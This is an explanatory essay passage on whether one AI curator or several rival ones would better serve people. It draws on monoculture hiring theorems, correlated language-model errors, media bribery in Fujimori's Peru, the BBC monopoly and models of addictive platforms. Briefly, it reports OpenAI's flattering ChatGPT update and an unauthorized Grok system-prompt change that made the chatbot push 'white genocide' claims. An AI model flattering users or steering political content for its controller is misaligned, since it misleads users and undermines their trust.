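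Suppose two record labels each want to sign one of three singers, and only one of them, Carla, will have a hit. Each label has its own scout, who ranks Carla first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A computer program does a little better, ranking her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. If both labels use the program, they sign the top two names on the same list and miss Carla 15% of the time.

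If both labels use their scouts, and the scouts err independently, the label that chooses first misses Carla 40% of the time. The other label's scout then passes over her only if he ranked her last (20%) or second to the other singer still available (10%). Both labels miss her 40% × 30% = 12% of the time, so together the less accurate scouts find her more often.

Each label still has a reason to use the program. If its rival uses a scout, switching to the program raises a label's chance of signing Carla from 44% to 47.5%. If its rival uses the program, its chance is 42.5% with the program and 42.25% with a scout. Both labels therefore switch, and each label's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%.

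Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, whatever the accuracy of the firms' own rankings, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A committee that has filled one post would then do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up.
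- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in one standard model of imperfect ranking. In another, sharing a ranking makes no difference at all.

The loss is often small. In one case with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the shared algorithm is good enough. For example, a program that ranked Carla last only 10% of the time would do better than the two scouts. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a result showing that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings always achieve at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more. That result depends on the freedom to choose, which people would not have if one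 curator served everyone.

### From hiring to attention

The theorem depends on Carla being able to sign with only one label, so if both want her, one has to settle for its second choice. Two feeds can both recommend her, which removes that mechanism. If the labels were feeds with separate audiences, each audience would hear Carla 65% of the time with the shared program and 60% of the time with a scout, so the shared program would be better for listeners.

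The result changes if only one feed needs to find Carla. The chance that at least one audience hears her is still 65% with the shared program, but it is 84% with independent scouts, because she goes unheard only if both scouts miss her. The scouts therefore do better if listeners use both feeds, or if fans in one audience tell people in the other. So the theorem doesn't apply directly to attention, but a related argument does, and it depends on how easily one curator's users learn about what another's have discovered.

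Singers and other creators also have a stake in whether everyone depends on the same system, because they compete for limited listening and viewing hours. When every decision-maker gives the same person the same result, researchers call it outcome homogenization. Critics of monoculture fear that anyone a shared algorithm rates poorly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this objection fails when the number of places is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the runner-up for one job gets the next, whereas with separate rankings, someone whom every firm ranks second can end up with nothing.

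The total amount of human attention is roughly fixed, but the number of creators who can receive it is not. A feed can give a million hours to one video or an hour each to a million videos, so a shared algorithm could leave more creators without an audience than several different ones would. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor. They expect competition to limit the problem, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. A single curator would have no competitors, so it would lack this reason to vary its choices. It might also serve minority tastes badly.

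They take more seriously the objection that a monoculture may fail to discover what is good. A curator has to show a video to learn how people respond to it. If the first few viewers happen to scroll past, a curator that always picks what looks best may never show the video again. Suppose a single curator permanently loses 30% of good new videos this way. Ten curators that learn separately would each lose 30%, but not the same 30%, so almost every good new video would find an audience somewhere, and the other curators could then discover it.

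Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a choice between two options whose quality people learn only by trying them. Given enough time, people who learn in separate groups are more likely to collectively produce the evidence that identifies the better option than people who all share one history. The proof assumes that anyone can pick either option no matter what others pick. This is true of videos and articles but not of jobs, so the result fits attention better than the hiring theorem does.

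Real platforms already guard against the problem to some extent. Google and Netflix deliberately show some items that look slightly worse to learn about them, and they also learn from users who ignore recommendations. A single curator could experiment more, since it would have no rival to lose users to. Personal agents may be a harder case, because people don't want their agent to book a restaurant that is probably worse for the benefit of future diners.

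A single algorithm also gives all creators the same target. Having several rankings can favour quality, because a better video tends to do well in all of them, while a trick that works on one may not work on another. But as Hedden and Raghavan point out, a creator could game just one ranking. They suggest averaging several rankings into one, which would reduce what a creator gains from each trick.

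### How different rival AI systems are

Most of these advantages depend on curators making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested that assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one large set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their mistakes may therefore become more alike.

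Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Hedden and Raghavan would object that an interview isn't a job, but for articles there is no later stage after curators choose what to show their readers.

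How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose three curators each fail on half of all days, and any two fail together on a quarter of days, as independent ones would. All three could still fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of days. Chen therefore counted the problems that every model got wrong. All 67 models in the test, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

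Question format also affected how often every model failed. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple choice, but every model got the same ten wrong when the models had to write their own answers. People mostly ask assistants open questions, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often assistants fail together.

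Asking several AI systems for a second opinion helps less when they share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models are about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Under the standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the correlation, adding more models would never raise that figure above 1.7.

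Larger models gave a similar result on forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, all now old, to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. But the correlation exaggerates the models' similarity, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question, for example, have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to experienced human forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

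Some systems do differ. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly correlated with the others' or with each other's (0.12). But in Spiro's forecasting test, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74, so two systems that differ on one task may not differ on another.

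Curators and assistants also handle many requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar their responses were in meaning. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. A Chinese model from DeepSeek and an American one from OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

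*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas have nothing in common. Such pairs typically have a similarity score of about 0.7, the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range. Some similarity remains after this correction, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the responses compared time to a river.

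People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

The similarity can also change with the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A company could add an instruction like that without its users having to do anything.

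None of these tests measured harm by curators to their users, so their figures can't be used directly in the failure calculation. But the results make the row with independent curators look unrealistic for assistants built on today's language models.

### Whether one system could contain the variety

If rival systems offer limited variety, a single curator might capture most of it by combining them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this for both the discovery problem and hiring. A single system that pooled everything the separate systems knew at the start made better choices than those systems did and learned about as much. But they point out that one hiring algorithm might use a personality test and another an applicant's social media posts, and a central designer may not find it worth paying for both when each adds only a little.

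Language models are easier to combine, because companies have already built them, but the gains so far are modest. On the maths problems, Chen's best single model got 83.6% right, and always picking a correct model when there was one would have raised that to 94.8%. But on a mix of easier questions, four methods of choosing a model for each question captured little or none of the possible gain. On a harder test, majority votes among three models scored ten percentage points lower, on average, than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

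Carefully choosing models that differ from one another reduces shared errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their responses together, since texts with a similar structure compress into a smaller file. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the relationship was modest. Differences in meaning gave no extra protection, so two assistants that express different opinions may still fail together. Groups of five models chosen for their structural differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

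The operator of such a curator would still choose the models, how to combine them and when to update them. OpenAI could have put ten different models behind ChatGPT in April 2025 and trained them all on the same thumbs-up clicks. Combining models can cancel out errors that differ between models, but it can't correct a flawed aim they all share or stop an owner from deliberately misusing the system.

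## Who controls a single curator

Misuse differs from error because somebody wants it to continue. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because the company had never meant ChatGPT to behave that way. An owner who wanted ChatGPT to flatter a politician would have kept the update. Better engineering doesn't remove this risk and may increase it, since a curator that understands people well is also more useful to whoever controls it, which could be the owner or a government using bribes, threats or the law.

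### What silence costs

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a politician who wants to hide bad news from voters. Voters can't tell whether she is good or bad at her job, but if she is bad, the media may find proof. She can then secretly offer each of *n* outlets money to keep quiet. The outlets that publish share an audience worth *a* in sales and advertising. If even one outlet publishes, every voter learns the news and she loses the election. Staying in office is worth *r* to her.

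Suppose ten outlets have the story and the audience is worth $2 million. If all ten published, each would earn $200,000. But an outlet that expects the other nine to stay quiet could earn the full $2 million by publishing alone, so it will refuse any smaller payment for its silence. The same is true of every outlet, so silencing all ten would cost $20 million, rather than the $2 million they would earn in total if they all published.

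Bribes also lose value on the way, because the politician has to hide them from prosecutors or disguise them as favourable regulations. Besley and Prat write this transaction cost as τ, the amount she spends for every $1 an outlet receives. She silences all the outlets if

*n* × τ × *a* < *r*

and the media stay free if the cost is greater than *r*. (If the two are equal, either can happen.) Suppose office is worth $25 million to her and τ is 1.5, so each outlet costs $3 million. She would pay $24 million to silence eight outlets, but not $27 million to silence nine. A single outlet with the whole audience would cost her only $3 million. To protect that outlet without adding rivals, τ would have to exceed 12.5, so that getting $1 to it cost her more than $12.50.

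Voters lose when a politician succeeds in silencing the media. If half of all politicians are good and the media find proof against 60% of the bad ones, free media raise the chance of a good politician in the next term from 50% to 65%, because voters can replace those who are exposed.

The value of τ depends partly on who owns an outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, unless something guarantees their independence, as at the BBC. They expect private companies with many shareholders to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is easier to influence because the government can reward those businesses instead of the outlet. This is a concern for AI curators, since most companies big enough to serve everyone also sell other things, some of them to governments.

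The evidence from real countries fits the model but doesn't prove it. In a sample of 88 countries, heads of government had held office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest newspaper owners had more than three-quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading this as cause and effect. A long-serving ruler could well be the reason a few owners dominate.

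### Peru's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the meetings, which left a rare record of what the bribes cost. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to secure Fujimori a third term.

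| | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total | Whose cooperation he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, a rough estimate | A majority on the Supreme Court, and friendly judges in sensitive cases |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | A majority in Congress |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

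The last column helps explain the prices. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority. He paid twelve opposition members to change parties, and if one had asked for too much, he could have tried another. He couldn't replace a television channel this way, because even one channel he failed to buy could expose him. Channel owners were also richer than judges, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap in bribes, since the channels were deep in debt.

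Montesinos paid Channel 2, which agreed to let him review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. The government also became the country's biggest advertiser and let media companies pay off tax debts by running free advertisements.

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, may have valued its reputation too highly to sell, or he may have thought the channel too small to matter. In September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels then broadcast the video too, perhaps because too many people had already seen or heard about it.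 Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

The video had more effect because the economy was weak and people were already protesting Fujimori's election victory that May, which had looked blatantly rigged. In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released tapes of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power.

Peru also departs from Besley and Prat's model, in which buying most of the outlets is useless because a single report informs every voter. In Peru, buying most of them worked for a while because the outlets that stayed honest were small. *El Comercio* and other publications kept criticizing the government, but Montesinos dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies. Fifty tiny curators beside one giant may therefore offer much less protection than fifty of equal size. They still offer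 some, since a report from a tiny curator can spread.

### When one threat reaches every outlet

The model also assumes that the politician has to deal with each outlet separately, but Peru's government could put pressure on other owners by seizing one channel. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe, and in 1997 his channel began to investigate Montesinos and the intelligence service. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The takeover brought protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, but it also showed other owners what might happen to them.

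When a law or regulator has power over every outlet, the number of outlets may not matter. In the earlier example, suppose the politician could threaten to cancel every outlet's licence, at a cost of $10 million in protests and lost support. If the outlets believed her, the threat would be worth making whether there were nine outlets or nine hundred.

Common ownership has a similar effect. An owner of nine outlets who suppresses a story gives up only one audience, worth $2 million, so they will accept a much smaller bribe than nine separate owners would demand in total. A company that supplies the model for many separately owned AI assistants could likewise bias them all, unless the firms selling the assistants notice and switch suppliers.

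A curator can also serve a government without suppressing any story. In Besley and Prat's model, outlets can only publish or withhold proof, but a ranking system can leave every article available and move those that are awkward for the government a few places down. A rival then has nothing as obvious to report as a withheld story.

### The BBC's monopoly

A single curator has no rivals to discourage it from staying silent, so it needs some other protection. The BBC, Britain's only licensed broadcaster from the 1920s until 1955, is the closest historical case of a single curator with a mission to improve people's lives, and Britain gave it several safeguards.

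The BBC began in 1922 as a company owned by radio manufacturers, who needed programmes so that people would buy their sets. John Reith, an engineer and clergyman's son, became its general manager. *British Broadcasting* (Coase, 1950) describes how he turned this commercial venture into a public service, meant to bring "all that is best in every department of human knowledge" into as many homes as possible. When critics complained that he didn't give the public what it wanted, Reith replied that few people know what they want "and very few what they need". On Sundays, the BBC broadcast nothing during church hours except religious services.

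Reith admitted that monopolies tend to become lazy and abuse their privileges. But he argued that central control saved money, prevented stations from interfering with one another and spread every improvement across the whole system. Above all, he thought a monopoly "essential ethically", because only a single broadcaster could maintain one set of standards throughout the country.

Reith's idea of public service sometimes worked against the BBC's shareholders. The company built powerful transmitters and relay stations so that people could listen on cheap sets, although some of the manufacturers that owned shares in it had planned to sell expensive ones. Reith wanted to end this conflict of interest by making the BBC a public corporation, and the government made it one in 1926.

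The corporation had real safeguards. Listeners paid for it through a licence fee, so no advertiser could threaten to withdraw money. Its own managers chose the programmes. Its royal charter came up for renewal every ten years, so Parliament and the public could regularly reconsider the arrangement. In Besley and Prat's terms, such safeguards raise τ, the cost of influencing an outlet.

But the government controlled the charter's renewal. In 1946, Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that it would renew the charter without a public inquiry. According to Monoskop's *Beveridge Committee*, Frederick Ogilvie, who had succeeded Reith as head of the BBC, was among those who protested, and he called the issue one of freedom.

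### Coase's objections

Coase, an economist, disputed each argument for the broadcasting monopoly. Somebody had to allocate wavelengths to prevent interference, but that body didn't also have to run the stations or make the programmes. In the United States, a government commission allocated wavelengths to independent stations. Several broadcasters could also have shared the licence fee. One organization might have been more efficient, but nobody had investigated the alternatives.

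Of the arguments for the BBC's monopoly, Coase thought Reith's ethical argument was the most powerful and the most troubling. Defenders of the monopoly said that only the BBC could be impartial, since a city council, newspaper or private company would have its own point of view. Coase replied that the BBC also had to decide which opinions deserved airtime. A single organization would have a bias too, "made more dangerous because it may not be easy to discover".

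Coase's example was Winston Churchill, whom the BBC kept off the air before the Second World War when he wanted to criticize the appeasement of Germany. People connected with the BBC later admitted that this was a mistake. Coase argued that a second broadcaster could have given Churchill airtime while the argument still mattered. The charter and the licence fee didn't help Churchill, because they protected only the BBC.

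Churchill was famous, so anyone with a radio could notice that he wasn't on it. A personalized AI curator could show a politician's speeches less often to undecided voters but as often as ever to committed supporters, who would be the most likely to complain. Someone would have to compare many people's feeds to discover this.

Coase also thought that the aim of raising people's taste had no natural limit. Listeners who disliked an improving talk could tune in to a foreign station. The BBC tried to hinder commercial broadcasts from abroad and companies that relayed programmes by wire. But listeners could also read a cheap novel or go to the cinema, so the same reasoning might justify controlling books and films. Coase called the philosophy behind this totalitarian or close to it, because it gave the state aims other than people's welfare as they themselves saw it. He did not conclude that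 Britain should end the monopoly.

The BBC's monopoly survived partly because influential people liked it. Coase remarked that the BBC gave the educated classes programmes they enjoyed and everyone else the programmes they were supposed to have. Newspapers mostly supported the monopoly, although one might have expected them to defend free speech. Coase suspected this was partly because they feared losing advertising to commercial stations.

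### What changed when ITV arrived

Opinion was still divided in the 1950s. An official committee under William Beveridge recommended keeping the BBC's monopoly, but Time reported a Gallup poll in which 52% of Britons thought the monopoly was bad and 65% thought the BBC might improve if it had a competitor. According to Monoskop's *Ronald Coase*, one committee member, the Conservative politician Selwyn Lloyd, dissented in language that echoed Coase's.

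Parliament ended the television monopoly with the Television Act 1954. The Act set up an authority to regulate commercial television and award regional franchises, as informitv's *70 years of ITV* (2025) explains. Critics feared a collapse in standards, so the scheme also required the new companies to make good-quality programmes, according to MoneyWeek's *22 September 1955*.

Three days before its rival ITV launched in September 1955, the BBC responded by raising its television output from 36 to about 49 hours a week, according to BVWS. Advertising funded ITV, and it needed a mass audience, which it attracted with quiz shows, variety and American comedies. It also made serious programmes, such as the current affairs series *This Week*, which ran from 1956 to 1978 (Kerrigan 2025, *70 years of ITV*).

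About 200,000 homes could receive ITV on its first night. By Christmas 1957, five million could, and ABC at Large's *The Battle For Your Favour* reports that ITV's audience was three times the BBC's in homes that received both. The BBC's and ITV's own measurements roughly agreed. These figures show what people chose to watch, but not whether it was good for them. They also show how little the BBC's earlier audience had revealed about what viewers wanted, because before 1955 viewers could only watch the BBC or switch off.

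Opinions of ITV's quality differed. Forty years later, the Independent's *Don't adjust your set* joked that the first night had brought no outbreak of mass depravity. The standard history of ITV, published by Palgrave, describes a service that became hugely popular but drifted away from some of its founders' ideals. The BBC kept its charter and licence fee, so Britain now had two broadcasters that answered to different funders. An advertiser who objected to a programme had no hold over the BBC, but the government still had legal power over both broadcasters.

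### Changing a chatbot's instructions

Keeping Churchill off the radio required the cooperation of BBC staff, any of whom could have objected. Changing what a chatbot tells millions of people may take one person a few minutes. Companies steer chatbots partly with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

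xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that xAI did not disclose who made it. It was the second such episode in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

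In response, xAI tightened its reviews, set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock and published Grok's system prompts. Published prompts let outsiders see a change like the one in May, but they don't reveal a bias that a company builds into the model during training. Publishing the prompts also didn't prevent further trouble. Later in 2025, xAI reversed some prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

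People noticed the May change quickly because it was clumsy. An instruction to describe one party's policies a little more warmly could have gone unnoticed for months.

### Owners, governments and feeds

A feed can change political opinions without answering any questions. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The 4,965 people who completed the experiment answered questions about their political views.

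Among participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who didn't. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party didn't change significantly.

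Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the switch, which likely explains the difference. If an owner deliberately biased a feed, removing the bias might therefore not undo its effects.

The experiment doesn't show that Musk, who had bought the platform the year before, tilted the feed on purpose. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. The evidence for a shift in opinion also comes from only about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from most users. The effects are small by the usual conventions, but the researchers point out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political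 opinions to the right* (2026) that these effects appeared within seven weeks, while people use such feeds for years.

A small effect on opinion matters more when one curator serves everyone. If a feed reaches a tenth of the population and shifts its users' answers to a question by five percentage points, national opinion shifts by half a point, and other feeds may shift it the other way. A single curator with the same effect would shift national opinion by five points.

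Governments can also decide who owns a feed. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly because lawmakers feared that China's government could use the algorithm to influence Americans. The sale went through in January 2026, after the Chinese government approved it. A new company, whose investors include the software firm Oracle, took over retraining the recommendation algorithm for American users. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake.

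Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argues that the deal made the original worries worse and describes the buyers as friends of President Trump. The change of owner doesn't prove that anyone has changed the feed for political reasons. But the law had given the government influence over who would control one of the country's most popular curators, and rival apps did not prevent that. Users kept the same app throughout, and Techdirt observed in July 2026 that most seemed to have accepted the new owners with little complaint.

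## Why rivals for attention may make their services worse

Rival curators make it harder for one owner or government to decide what everyone sees, but they also compete for the same hours of people's days. A company can win those hours with a better service or with one that is harder to put down. If making a service harder to put down works, each company may have to copy its rivals' tricks to keep its share of users' time, even if all of them would rather not. Economists call this a race to the bottom and have worked out some of the conditions under which they would expect it.

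### Two platforms and one evening

In *Addictive Platforms* (2022, published in 2023), the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim model platforms that are free to use and earn more from advertising the longer people stay. Each platform chooses its addictiveness, *d*. Raising *d* makes a service worse to join but makes each further minute on it more tempting to users who have joined. Ichihashi and Kim's examples of addictive features include Facebook's thumbs-up, WhatsApp's double ticks and video games' loot boxes, which hand out random prizes. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025) adds autoplay, infinite scrolling and push notifications.

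The platforms choose *d* at the same time. The user sees their choices, decides which to join, and then divides her time among those she joins. A platform that raises *d* takes time from its rivals, an effect called business stealing. But if it raises *d* too far, she won't join it, because she can spend her time on the others.

Suppose that *a* hours on a platform are worth

u(a, d) = 1 − e<sup>−(a − d)</sup>

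to the user. She then has to put in *d* hours just to break even. She has two hours to spend, and nothing better to do with them.

If there is only one platform and she joins it, she spends both hours there. The platform earns the same at any *d* up to 2, the point at which she would stop joining. If it favours her when it has nothing to gain by doing otherwise, it sets *d* = 0, and she gets 1 − e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.865.

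With two platforms, she divides her time so that the last minute is worth the same on each. The first platform therefore gets 1 + (d₁ − d₂)/2 hours. If both start at *d* = 0, each gets an hour and her total value is 2(1 − e<sup>−1</sup>) ≈ 1.264. If the first platform then raises its *d* to 0.2, it gets 1.1 hours and its rival gets 0.9, while her total falls to 1.187. She still uses both, because using only the rival would give her 0.865.

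The rival has the same reason to raise its own *d*. Both stop when she is just willing to keep the two of them, so that two platforms with an hour each are worth the same to her as one with two hours:

2(1 − e<sup>−(1 − d)</sup>) = 1 − e<sup>−(2 − d)</sup>

Collecting the terms in *d* gives e<sup>d</sup> = 1/(2e<sup>−1</sup> − e<sup>−2</sup>) ≈ 1.665, so *d* ≈ 0.51. Either side of the equation then gives her about 0.775, less than she got from one platform. The platforms gain nothing, since each still gets one hour.

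Part of what changes between these cases is the number of services. To separate that from the effect of rivalry, Ichihashi and Kim also consider a single owner that runs several services as a bundle. With two hours to spend, the results are:

| Number of services | What the user gets from one owner (*d* = 0) | Addictiveness with rival owners | What the user gets from rival owners |
|---|---|---|---|
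| 1 | 0.865 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.264 | 0.51 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 1.460 | 0.22 | 1.085 |
| 4 | 1.574 | 0.12 | 1.261 |

Three rivals serve the user better than two, and better than a monopolist with one service. With more services to choose from, she loses less by dropping any one of them, so each has to be more restrained. But she would always do better if one owner ran all of the same services. The comparison with an owner of several services is more relevant here, because a single curator for everybody would presumably offer more than one kind of thing to read and watch.

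In the model, if one of the two platforms keeps *d* = 0, the other can raise its own to about 0.87 before the user drops it. The restrained platform then gets 0.57 hours and its rival gets 1.43. But the user is better off, with 0.865 rather than 0.775, because she could always use the restrained platform alone. A well-meaning curator can therefore protect people even when they spend most of their time elsewhere, if it can survive on 43% less of their time.

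### When one owner is worse

In the example so far, the user's two hours are fixed, so addictive design can only change how she divides them. Suppose instead that she can spend as long as she likes, but loses more from each extra hour than from the last because it cuts into work and then into sleep. Let her total loss from spending *a* hours be *a*²/4.

| | Addictiveness | Hours spent | What the user gets |
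|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Two services, one owner | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Two services, rival owners | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.30 |

Addictive design now increases the total time she spends, so a single owner wants more of it. The owner raises *d* until she is about to quit both services, which leaves her with no net benefit. Rivals can't go that far, because she could drop one and keep the other, freeing some of the hours she can least spare. Competition helps her here, though she would get 0.54 from the same two services if neither were addictive.

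Ichihashi and Kim plot a case between these two, in which each hour spent reduces the user's payoff by 0.5. She does better with one platform if she has less than about 0.8 hours to spend, and better with two if she has somewhat more. If she has two hours or more, she gets nothing either way. She then has so much time that using one platform no longer affects what she gains from another, so each can exploit her as if it were the only one.

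The effect of rivalry in practice depends partly on where an addictive app's extra hours come from. Rivalry is likely to do harm if the hours come mostly from other apps. If they come mostly from sleep, a monopolist has more to gain from addictive design, and rivals may restrain it.

In both cases, the monopolist in this model seeks as much of the user's time as it can get, not her wellbeing, and it sets *d* = 0 only when addictiveness wouldn't gain it more time. Even then, the result depends on assuming that it favours the user when it is indifferent. If it chose the highest *d* she would accept, she would gain nothing, and two rivals would be better for her. A curator that aimed at her wellbeing would set *d* = 0 in every case, but the model can't show that anyone would build one or that it would keep that aim.

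The tie disappears if addictive features cost money to develop, since a monopolist won't pay for features that don't increase the time users spend. Ichihashi and Kim prove that if these features are expensive enough, rivals choose more addictiveness than a single owner of the same services would, even when users have plenty of time. The rivals also hurt themselves, because each pays for features whose effects mostly cancel out. They would all earn more under a common limit on addictiveness, although each would want to break it.

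### What the result depends on

The model assumes that users see how addictive a service is before they join. It describes someone who stays off an app because she knows she would overuse it, but not someone who can join and use the app in moderation. It also leaves out people who don't foresee the problem. They would probably fare worse, because a platform has no reason to make its service less addictive if addictiveness keeps nobody away.

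It also assumes that holding people's attention means giving them a worse service. If a feature, such as a search function that finds what people want, both holds attention and improves the service, competition produces more of it and users gain. Real platforms have features of both kinds.

Ichihashi and Kim show that the model can describe data collection as well as habits. A platform that requires more personal data is less attractive to join, but it can tailor its service better, so users have more reason to stay once they have handed the data over. A personal agent that requires access to all of a user's email could fit this description. The model would then predict that rival agents ask for more data than users would like.

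The prediction reverses when the user can join at most one platform. A platform then does best by setting *d* = 0, because it can no longer take part of her time while a rival keeps the rest. In practice, people use several video and social media apps on the same day. But if they come to rely on one personal agent each, companies would have to compete to be chosen, and in this model that kind of competition helps users. The benefit would weaken if people couldn't judge an agent before choosing it or couldn't leave it later.

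### Limiting use and charging a price

Governments have tried limiting how long people can use addictive services. In 2007, China began requiring game developers to reduce or stop rewards after a player had spent a certain number of hours on a game. A US bill, the SMART Act, proposed that companies limit the time users may spend on their services.

In the model, such limits work well against a monopolist. In the example with rising costs, a single service left the user with nothing. A limit of 0.85 hours, the time she would stay if the service weren't addictive, removes the platform's reason to make it addictive. The platform then sets *d* = 0, and she gets 0.39.

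The same kind of limit is much less effective against rivals, because they still compete for whatever time remains. With two services, the equivalent limit of 1.13 hours in total lowers *d* only from 0.20 to 0.19, and what she gets barely changes. Ichihashi and Kim prove that no limit on total time brings rivals' addictiveness down to zero, but a separate limit for each service can, because no service can then take time from another. In the example, a limit of 0.57 hours on each would give her the full 0.54.

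People can't easily get these benefits by setting limits for themselves. One person among millions has no effect on how a platform designs its service, so in the model everyone keeps the freedom to use it for as long as possible, even though they would all be better off if everyone accepted a limit.

Charging users a flat fee, as Netflix does, changes a platform's incentives because the platform earns nothing extra from another hour of viewing. Every platform then sets *d* = 0 and charges a price equal to what it adds to the user's total.

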